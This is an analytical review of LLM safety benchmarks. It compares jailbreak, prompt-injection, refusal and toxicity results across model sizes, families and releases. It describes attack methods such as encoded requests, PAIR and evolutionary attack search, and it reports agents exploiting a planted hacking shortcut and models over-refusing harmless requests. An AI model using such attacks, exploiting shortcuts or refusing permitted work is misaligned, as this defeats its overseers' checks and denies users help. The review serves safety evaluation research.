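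The effect of size varies with the kind of failure a benchmark measures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the trends in earlier work as mixed and dependent on the risk and the method. It also notes that most studies use only two to five model sizes or mix model families.

Larger models tend to do better when the harm is fairly obvious. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, found higher average safety scores for larger models in all five model series it compared. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that larger models were statistically better at avoiding harmful content in tests covering dangerous instructions, criminal advice and unauthorised medical guidance. But size did not correlate meaningfully with resistance to jailbreaks, and less capable models resisted encoded requests better, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had resisted requests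 in Base64.

*SafeRBench* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. It found that safety improved with size at first, but that further scaling could erode it because the larger models helped too readily.

Noticing an unstated danger is a different skill from refusing a harmful order, and increasing model size improves it much less. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners on harmless instructions in risky settings, such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. A formal checker, rather than a language model, determined whether each plan worked and whether it caused danger. Among 18 open-weight models from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points, but the rate of avoiding danger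 by only 4.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the share that were workable multiplied by the share that were safe. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. A benchmark that reported only safe completions would have made them look much safer than they were.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used newly written harmful prompts that models could not have seen in training. Qwen3.5 models responded safely about 99% of the time at every size from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, although they refused roughly a fifth of harmless prompts. Gemma 3's safety rate fell from 93.8% at 1 billion parameters to 85.5% at 27 billion, apparently because the larger model added an ethical warning and then complied. The Gemma result needs caution because a second table in the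 paper gives the 27-billion version a safety rate of 13.5% under the main judge.

Evidence on release date is also mixed. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models from the Phare benchmark, describes recent models as generally safer but finds no progress against encoded jailbreaks. A newer model may refuse plain requests more reliably but still fail against older jailbreaks. Berenstein used only well-documented jailbreaks, and most Google models resisted them less than half the time.

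### The gap between proprietary and open-weight models

The largest difference in the hospital survey was between proprietary models, which had a median violation rate of 23.7%, and open-weight models, which had a median of 72.8%. Keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model refuse, however, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest kind of proprietary model in the sample, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

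The difference between proprietary and open-weight models may partly be a difference in size. The open-weight group includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, but companies rarely publish the size of their proprietary models, so outside researchers can't match the two groups by size.

The gap in violation rates between open-weight and proprietary models may also reflect how advanced the models are. Nakao and Takemoto found lower rates for proprietary models throughout the period, so release date alone cannot account for the gap. But an open-weight model may still be a year behind a proprietary one released on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best proprietary ones in general capability.

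Companies that sell access to their models may also spend more on safety, or add a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts and answers. A test through the company's service measures the model and any guard model together, whereas a downloaded model usually runs without a guard.

Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences, but the results depend on the test. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. It did worse than every proprietary model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DTap tests agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and many of its requests present credential theft or weakened permissions as routine work. When Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil tested models on single harmful prompts, GPT-OSS-120B ranked first of 24 with a safety rate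 of 99.4%, ahead of the proprietary GPT-5 at 96.9%.

In other comparisons, too, the gap between open and closed models depends on what is measured. *DeepSight* (2026) reports very similar safety for the two groups on text, but a wider gap when images are involved. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, closed models refused more often than open ones (58.2% against 44.0%), but when models answered, the two groups' answers were about equally harmful.

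The evidence that spending makes models more resistant to jailbreaks comes mainly from differences that size and ability don't explain. Berenstein found that every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while all the Google models except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half, and attributed such gaps to investment and engineering. Davies (2025) gave a similar explanation in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute. Capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Neither source reports what any developer spent, so the results could reflect better methods rather than more spending.

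## One model family at several sizes

Developers often release a model in several sizes at about the same time. Comparing these models tests the effect of size better than comparing unrelated ones, because the same team built them in the same months, probably with the same rules about what to refuse and much of the same safety data. If the smaller model fails more often, neither the developer nor the release date can explain the difference. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that models in one family have consistent safety training because the same team released them in the same period.

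The assumption can fail. Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones, and other developers make small models by pruning, which removes parts of a larger model. A small model may therefore have copied its refusals from a teacher model, or skipped a safety stage that the largest model had. Comparing models within a family measures the combined effect of size and anything else the developer changed.

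In 2024, HarmBench found little link between size and robustness within families. Later comparisons do find differences, but they run in both directions.

### OpenAI's large and small siblings

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models released together in July 2026: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI describes Terra and Luna as smaller than Sol but gives no parameter counts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model behaved safely.

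| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about violent crime | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Requests about non-violent crime | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Hateful content | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gory content | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Self-harm, in long conversations with a simulated user | 85.6 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
| Prompt injection in search results and function calls | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
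| Coding without overwriting the user's changes | 83 | 81 | 73 |

The smaller models handled harmful requests about as well as the large one. OpenAI tested eight categories of forbidden content, and Luna scored at least as well as Sol in six. It scored much lower only on gore, a category that covers gratuitous description rather than help with violence. Luna also overwrote users' work more often than Sol, but avoiding this takes skill as well as caution, because the model has to keep track of which changes are the user's while it finishes a difficult task.

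The choice of prompts may slightly favour the small models. OpenAI built the content tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If those models were mostly flagships, the tests cover more of the flagships' weaknesses than the small models'.

The models in the next family differ much more clearly, but only under attack. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI released its flagship, Astra, on 3 September 2026 and two cheaper models, again named Sol and Luna, on 22 September. The first three rows below come from a refusal test on biology, and the rest from a fixed set of jailbreaks. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

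| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to severe biology requests | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Safe response to dual-use biology requests | 97.0 | 98.0 | 96.2 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 97.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Jailbreaks resisted: high-risk biology | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Jailbreaks resisted: severe biology | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Jailbreaks resisted: moderate violence | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
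| Jailbreaks resisted: severe violence | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Jailbreaks resisted: cyberattacks | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

In the refusal test, Luna was within two percentage points of Astra on severe biology requests. With jailbreaks on severe biology, Luna failed 27.0% of the time and Astra 1.8%. The margins of error are about 4 points for Luna and under 2 for Astra, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

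Luna refused slightly more of the harmless biology requests than the flagship, Astra, so extra caution in Astra cannot explain the gap either. Luna was worse at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which suggests it is less skilled at telling them apart.

Cyberattacks are an exception to the pattern, because Luna resisted more of these jailbreaks than the more capable Sol. Their confidence intervals are close but don't overlap (83.8 to 90.5 for Luna, 75.4 to 83.5 for Sol). OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. If so, the jailbreak scores understate how much worse Luna is at recognising harm.

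The card is also weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI states that Sol and Luna use "the same types of data and training" as Astra, but the amounts may differ. Astra's lead could therefore come from its size, more adversarial training, or both.

These scores measure the models alone, without the guard models OpenAI runs around them. Those safeguards can also vary by model size. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check a model's answer as it is generated and can stop it on sensitive subjects. It lists them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. OpenAI matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities, so a small model may have fewer safeguards because the developer expects it to do less damage.

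When models act as agents, a smaller model can behave better than a larger one from the same family. OpenAI gave its models difficult hacking exercises that contained a honeypot, a planted shortcut that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. None of the three GPT-6 models tried. Luna may have tried less often partly because it is a weaker agent and failed to notice the shortcut in some cases.

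*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's news report on OpenAI's October 2026 update, gives similar figures for a test of whether models respect warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol got round the restrictions 34% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 27%. The rates for the updated GPT-6 versions were 28% and 15.9%. Sol resisted slightly more prompt injection attempts than Luna (97.13% compared with 95.80%), and both scored above 99% on conflicting instructions.

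When Deniz and colleagues tested plain requests, size also made little difference among the Qwen3.5 models, and the larger Gemma 3 models did worse than the smaller ones.

### Attacks that work better on the larger sibling

Three studies from 2025 found that larger models were easier to jailbreak than smaller ones from the same family. All three used attacks that work only if the model can interpret them.

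- Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, found that their attack succeeded more often against the larger models in five families, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on three question sets.
- Meng and colleagues found that success rose with size in Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, but fell with size in Llama 3.
- Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, found that Llama 3.1 became less safe against their attack as it grew from 8 billion to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

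Sachdeva and colleagues scored answers the most carefully, counting one as harmful only when both GPT-4 and a human reviewer judged it so. This makes it unlikely that garbled text distorted the comparison. With 50 questions in each set and five pairs of models, the difference on any one set has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, but the results are consistent across all three sets. One pair, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a poor match because GPT-3.5 Turbo is more than a year older, so the models differ in age and training as well as size.

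Meng and colleagues also ran several older attacks on the same models, which makes their results less uniform than their summary suggests. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with one try per instruction and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Each cell gives the smaller model's rate first. PAIR is the rewriting attack from the survey by Wang and colleagues, and ReNe is another published attack. The last column shows the version of Meng and colleagues' own attack that worked better on most models.

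| Family | ReNe (%) | PAIR (%) | Meng and colleagues' attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 25.6 → 19.0 | 0.6 → 11.7 | 60.2 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 32.7 → 21.7 | 1.1 → 15.8 | 65.4 → 73.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 48.7 → 47.3 | 14.2 → 20.8 | 28.7 → 39.4 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 51.2 → 47.8 | 9.2 → 13.3 | 27.9 → 52.8 |

PAIR worked better on the larger model in every pair, and ReNe worked better on the smaller one, although the ReNe differences for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. Even the two versions of the paper's own attack gave conflicting results for Gemma 2. The version not shown succeeded slightly less often against the larger model (87.7%) than against the smaller one (90.6%).

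Size and robustness therefore have no single relationship within a model family. Opposite effects may have cancelled out in HarmBench's results, as they did in Wang and colleagues' survey.

### Understanding that outruns safety training

The three teams explain the reversal in related ways. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute it to the larger models' skill at following instructions, including those in the attack. Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model's growing usefulness reduces its safety. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between what a model can understand and what its safeguards recognise. The same request can be worded in endless ways, and safety training can include only some of them. Wei and colleagues made much the same argument in 2023 about skills that safety training never covered.

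A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the gap explanation predicts. Let u be the share of possible disguises that a model can see through, and c the share where it also refuses the request. The model is vulnerable to the rest, u − c.

| Model | u | c | Open to attack (u − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, narrow safety training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Large, narrow safety training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
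| Large, broad safety training | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With narrow training, the large model is four times as vulnerable to disguised harmful requests as the small one, even though it refuses more kinds of disguise. With broader training, the large model becomes the less vulnerable of the two, because the small model cannot learn to refuse harmful requests that it fails to recognise. On this account, greater capability increases both the risk and the level of safety that training can achieve, and the breadth of the training determines which effect is larger.

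OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related weakness in training focused on refusals, which can leave a model brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. For GPT-5, the company moved to safe completions, a method that judges whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request looks malicious. Disguising a request should then matter less, because a dangerous answer is dangerous however the user words the question. OpenAI applied the method to every GPT-5 model, including the mini and nano versions, and reports that controlled experiments showed better safety, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

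Two models of similar size also show how much coverage matters. Meng and colleagues ran an older attack called DRA, which succeeded 75.6% of the time against Qwen 2 7B and 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model's resistance didn't extend to their own method, which succeeded against it 65.4% of the time. They suggest that a model is likely to reject attacks its developer considered during safety training.

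Some of the reversal may come from a failure to understand the prompt, as with the weakest models in the small-model surveys. Goldstein and colleagues disguised a harmless question, asking for the capital of France, in the same way as their harmful ones. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 answered correctly, while the 8-billion version repeated "Hello, World!" over and over.

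To show that the gap itself widens, a study would have to compare refusals only on disguised requests that both models understand. Goldstein and colleagues came close by sorting replies into unreadable, refused, irrelevant and relevant. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models are the useful ones to compare, because both could understand the harmless question. But the test used 50 harmful prompts and a single model family, so a 10-point difference between those two models could easily be due to chance.

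### The exceptions

Llama 3 fits Meng and colleagues' findings poorly, since the 70-billion-parameter model resisted their attack far better than the 8-billion one. They point out that the larger model's training data run to December 2023, compared with March 2023 for the smaller model, and suppose that it also received more recent safety data. But a cutoff date is weak evidence about safety training, which comes later and uses different data. Their comparison also assumes that models in the same family had the same safety training. If the two Llama 3 models did not, that assumption fails for Llama 3 and becomes doubtful for the other families.

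Gaps in safety training explain the Llama 3 results better than a general trade-off between usefulness and safety does. The larger model was safer against two of the attacks in the table and weaker against PAIR, as we would expect if its safety training covered some kinds of attack and missed others. If safety generally fell with size, the larger model should have been weaker against all three.

GPT-6 is a harder test because the jailbreaks used against it were sophisticated, yet the largest model still did best. OpenAI trained the family against attacks written by other models, but half of the prompts in each jailbreak test came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Astra's high scores therefore reflect more than memory of particular attacks. This roughly matches the last row of the invented table, where broad training makes better understanding an advantage.

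The trade-off explanation fits GPT-6 poorly. Astra is the most capable of the three models, and it resisted the most jailbreaks while answering the most harmless biology questions. Luna is capable enough that confusion probably gives it little protection. It developed working exploits for 11.6% of the challenges in one hacking benchmark, which makes it far more capable than the small open models that lose track of long prompts.

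However, GPT-6 and the 2024 families differ in developer as well as in breadth of safety training, and they were tested with different attacks and judges. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much adversarial training each GPT-6 model received. A direct test would be to train one family twice, once on narrow safety data and once on broad, and run the same attacks on every size of both versions.

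## Older and newer releases from the same developer

Nakao and Takemoto found fewer violations among the newer models in their sample of 72, but a trend across many companies may partly reflect which companies released models when. Comparing successive releases in one product line avoids this problem by holding the developer fixed, although a new model still differs from its predecessor in pretraining data, capability and safety training all at once.

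The clearest improvement is in Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest class of model. Anthropic (2026) tested Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, alongside the year-older Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the first row, and higher is better in the others.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
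| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 83.2 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9 | 82.6 | 79.5 |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6 | 84.3 | 81.0 |

These results describe the models alone, without the extra protections in Anthropic's products.

The prompt injection test comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company, and two government institutes in Britain and the United States. The score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. It cannot go above 100%, so it compresses differences between weak models. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.832 would give p ≈ 11.2% for Haiku 4.5, and the same calculation would give about 0.5% for Haiku 5.5. A single attempt would then be about 23 times less likely to succeed against the newer model, whereas a run of 15 is 12 times less likely to succeed.

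The conversion is rough because some kinds of work are much easier to attack than others. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists form filling and data entry on a desktop among the model's main uses, so the model is most vulnerable in an area where many customers will use it.

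The refusal tests were smaller. Anthropic gave the models control of a computer in a closed environment and asked them to do 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and spreading harmful content. The rise of 24 percentage points between the two Haiku models is far larger than chance would produce, but Haiku 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 is three or four tasks and could easily be luck.

The coding test also measured over-refusal. It paired 61 harmful requests with 61 permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each one ten times. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, and refused more of the harmful ones. This suggests that the newer model is better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious.

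Opus 5.5's lower refusal rate probably reflects a different balance between helping with legitimate security work and refusing malicious requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often.

### Where the older Haiku models were weak

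Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The older model gave harmless responses to 99.72% of direct requests, compared with 99.38% for Haiku 4.5 and 98.76% for the larger Opus 4.1. The difference between the two Haiku models was not statistically significant.

Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas when a simulated user worked towards something harmful over a conversation of up to 15 turns. Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any risk area. For example, when a user claimed to be a molecular biologist and then drifted towards questions about weapons, Haiku 3.5 kept treating the claim as true more often than Haiku 4.5 did.

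Haiku 3.5 also refused 4.26% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. The refused questions included one about the signs of radicalisation that parents should watch for. Together, the two weaknesses suggest that Haiku 3.5 relied heavily on wording, so that it was more likely to refuse a request containing alarming words and more likely to comply with one that had a respectable introduction.

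That reliance on wording occasionally made the older model safer. Haiku 3.5 refused outright when asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, while Haiku 4.5 gave warnings and then a theoretical outline, apparently because it assumed an academic purpose. Anthropic judged the outline too vague to be dangerous, but said it was working to make refusals more consistent.

Haiku 5.5 improved further in long conversations, though not on every subject. In election tests, where a simulated user sought material such as false voting information, it behaved properly throughout in 99% of conversations without a system prompt, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it also improved on surveillance and influence operations. It did worse than Haiku 4.5 on weapons when testers used it through the developer service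 without a system prompt, so a company that builds on the model without writing its own instructions would get the weaker behaviour.

### The same old model with two different scores

Comparing scores from different reports can distort the size of an improvement. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier tests of Opus 4.6, reports a refusal rate of 77.68% on malicious computer tasks for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's October 2026 figure for the same model is 58.9%. Using the earlier figure as the baseline for Haiku 5.5 would suggest a gain of 5 points instead of 24.

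Haiku 4.5's over-refusal rate likewise rose from 0.02% in its own system card to 3.05% in Pogorelec's account of the Haiku 5.5 tests. Haiku 5.5 scored 0.82% in those tests. A released model does not start refusing more by itself, so the prompts, the instructions or the scoring must have changed. Only results from the same round of testing can show how two releases differ.

### What changed between the releases

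Anthropic describes the training of both models only in general terms. Haiku 4.5 received "substantial posttraining", including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. Haiku 5.5 also had substantial post-training, aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The descriptions do not include how many attacks were used in training each model or how much Anthropic spent on safety.

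Haiku 5.5 is also far more capable than Haiku 4.5. It scored 1620 on GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1840 for the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5, according to launch figures in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that users cannot turn off the new model's reasoning, which it does before it answers. More time to think could help a model notice a hidden instruction even if its safety training had not changed.

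Greater size is a less likely explanation. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, but it cut the price by 90% for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which it would be unlikely to do for a much larger model.

The gains were uneven, which suggests they came from targeted training more than from general ability. Resistance to prompt injection improved enormously, over-refusal fell moderately, and behaviour in some weapons conversations got worse. If general ability alone were responsible, a model that understands context better should have improved in those conversations too. However, this evidence is indirect, and a more capable model may also learn more from the same safety data.

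Anthropic's larger models give another reason to doubt that ability alone makes a model robust. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its hacking tests, but somewhat less robust in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. The next release, Opus 5, reversed the decline. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

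### Successors that did worse

Other releases show the same pattern as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless responses to direct requests, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also described the results for Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, as mixed compared with those for Mythos 5. These changes are small, and the models mostly behave well.

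Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found a larger reversal in Google's open-weight Gemma models. He tested one model from each of four generations, using a search that alters and combines existing attacks. The search keeps the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy (such as role-play or posing as an authority), encoding (such as Base64 or deliberate misspelling) and type of harm.

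Each run had 200 rounds of 50 attacks. Llama-3.1-8B judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if the attacked model did not refuse and its answer contained harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of filled squares whose best attack worked. It measures how many kinds of weakness a persistent attacker can find, rather than how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

Mitra ran the search three times on each model and also sent 400 HarmBench requests without search. The table gives success rates in percent, with the search results averaged over the three runs.

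| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Requests without search | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| After search, all categories | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| After search, cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| After search, misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |

Gemma 3 did worse than its predecessor and its successor in every run. Mitra does not call the difference statistically significant, because three runs per model are too few to show that. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Gemma 2's results also varied widely, from 9.7% to 30.6%.

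The results on requests without search are stronger evidence for the reversal than Mitra suggests. With 400 requests per model, the 6-point gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen, provided that the judge made similar mistakes on both models.

The judge is the weakest part of the study. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, checked 52 answers, and its labels matched 34 of the judge's 46 harmful labels. They matched on 18 of 21 cybercrime answers, but only 6 of 9 on misinformation and 5 of 10 on copyright. Cohen's kappa for the harmful label was 0.15, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all items in a sample carry the same label, as they did here. The sharp drop in successful cybercrime attacks on Gemma 4 is therefore better supported than the exact rates for misinformation.

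An average across categories can also hide a decline in one of them. Gemma 4 had the lowest overall rate, but it was far easier to use for misinformation than Gemma 1 or Gemma 2, so whether the newest model is the safest depends on the type of harm.

Size cannot explain how the four models ranked, because each generation in the test was larger than the last, yet the third was the worst and the fourth the best. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so any such damage was avoidable. Other possible causes are a change in post-training, an unlucky mix of training data, or greater ability that gave the search more to exploit.

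In the results without search, Gemma 3 failed about twice as often as Gemma 2 even on plainly worded requests. This is some evidence against greater ability as the main cause. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil also found that the larger Gemma 3 models tended to give an ethical warning and then comply, which suggests a fault in what Google taught that generation to do.

### Two ways for a model to be old

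Telling the effect of poorer training apart from the effect of attacks invented since release takes four failure rates:

| | Attacks known when the old model came out | Attacks invented since |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

The difference A − C measures progress in training against familiar attacks. The difference (B − A) − (D − C) measures how much more later attacks harm the old model than the new one. Subtracting D − C is necessary because later attacks may be stronger against every model. Most comparisons of releases use a single set of attacks, which is not enough for this calculation.

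Mitra's study partly tests the second kind of weakness by replaying each finished set of attacks on the other three generations, whether older or newer. Attacks developed against Gemma 4 did not work well on Gemma 1, though they should have if newer attacks were especially dangerous to older models. Replayed attacks drew harmful answers from Gemma 1 only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, close to the 5.2% for requests without any search. Across all pairs of generations, the range was 1.4% to 7.9%.

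Gemma 1 failed to refuse about half of the replayed attacks, compared with 14% to 18% for Gemma 4, but most of Gemma 1's answers contained nothing harmful. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, which made transfer rates between generations appear much higher.

The low transfer rates are easy to misread because they count every attack in a set, including those that failed on the model they were bred on. Among attacks bred on Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the successful ones carried over. The results in the other direction are much less conclusive. Only 12.3% of the attacks bred on Gemma 4 worked on Gemma 4 itself. If those attacks account for all the successes on Gemma 1, between 38% and 64% of them carried over to the older model, but if the successes came from other attacks in the set, almost none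 did.

The attacks evolved on Gemma 4 were also new only in their details, because every run used the same six strategies and six encodings. Replaying these attacks tests whether particular prompts transfer, but cannot show the effect of a new method.

Running a recent method on an old model is closer to what an attacker would do today. For example, Mitra's search raised Gemma 1's failure rate by 16 points, from 5.2% to 21.3%. The same search added 8 points for Gemma 4 and 22 for Gemma 3. The increase was therefore larger for the oldest model than for the newest, but largest for Gemma 3, which was released a year after Gemma 1.

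A later attack can defeat a model that resisted an earlier one. Llama 3.1 8B withstood the older DRA attack but not the newer one by Meng and colleagues. In the table, A was close to zero and B was high. However, the two attacks differ in more than their dates. The comparison also includes no newer Llama model, so it cannot show whether later safety training would have helped.

Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 contains the most direct test of a recent attacker on an old model. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 58% of coding attempts and 19% of computer-use attempts against Haiku 4.5, but in fewer than 0.1% of either against Haiku 5.5.

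Part of that gap may exist because the attacker was trained against older models. Mitra found that attacks developed on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, while a search aimed at Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time, about five times as often. Even if an attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 did ten times better than Gray Swan's, it would succeed less than 1% of the time, far below the 19% and 58% for Haiku 4.5.

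## Toxic text: what prompted-generation tests show

To measure how readily a model writes abuse, researchers give it the opening of a text, sample several continuations, and score each one with a toxicity classifier, a program trained to recognise abusive language. Before post-training, models of very different sizes write toxic text about equally often. Afterwards, the rate depends mostly on how the developer post-trained the model, and much less on its size.

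Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, set the pattern for these tests. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each one in half and used the first half as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments, then gave each continuation a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The study reported two figures:

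- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

Gehman and colleagues tested only pretrained models, and size made almost no difference. The smallest version of GPT-2 had toxicity probabilities of 48% on harmless prompts and 88% on toxic ones. For GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, the figures were 50% and 87%.

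### How the number of samples changes the score

Both figures rise as the model writes more continuations. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, here 1 − 0.958^n, would give these shares:

| Continuations per prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
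|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 4.2% | 19% | 35% | 66% | 99% |

Real prompts differ in risk, which slows the rise. If a tenth of the prompts produce toxic text 42% of the time and the rest never do, the overall share of toxic continuations is still 4.2%, but 25 tries per prompt produce a toxic continuation for only 10% of prompts.

This affects a comparison in *RealToxicityPrompts* itself. PPLM, a method of reducing toxicity by adjusting the model's internal activity during generation, was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt. Its toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 17%. A GPT-2 model given extra training on non-toxic text had a probability of 23%, but this was measured with 25 continuations per prompt. With 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 17% to 37%, because 1 − (1 − 0.17)^2.5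 ≈ 0.37. The scores therefore can't show which method worked better.

### Larger untuned models echo the prompt

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) ran the test on DeepMind's Gopher family, six models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. None had received post-training. When the prompt was toxic, the larger models wrote more toxic continuations on average, but the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters.

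Part of the difference came from small models failing to follow the prompt, as TinyLlama did with complicated jailbreaks. After a prompt that called a politician racist and sexist, the 44-million-parameter model produced garbled campaign news, which scored 0.10, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model added more insults and scored 0.59.

The trend disappears when the measure is toxicity probability over 25 continuations. The table shows four of the Gopher models, followed by two models of similar size trained on other text. C4 is a collection of web pages filtered to remove offensive material.

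| Model | No prompt (%) | Harmless prompts (%) | Toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family, 44M | 20 | 37 | 85 |
| Gopher family, 1.4B | 19 | 44 | 91 |
| Gopher family, 7.1B | 13 | 36 | 87 |
| Gopher family, 280B | 15 | 38 | 89 |
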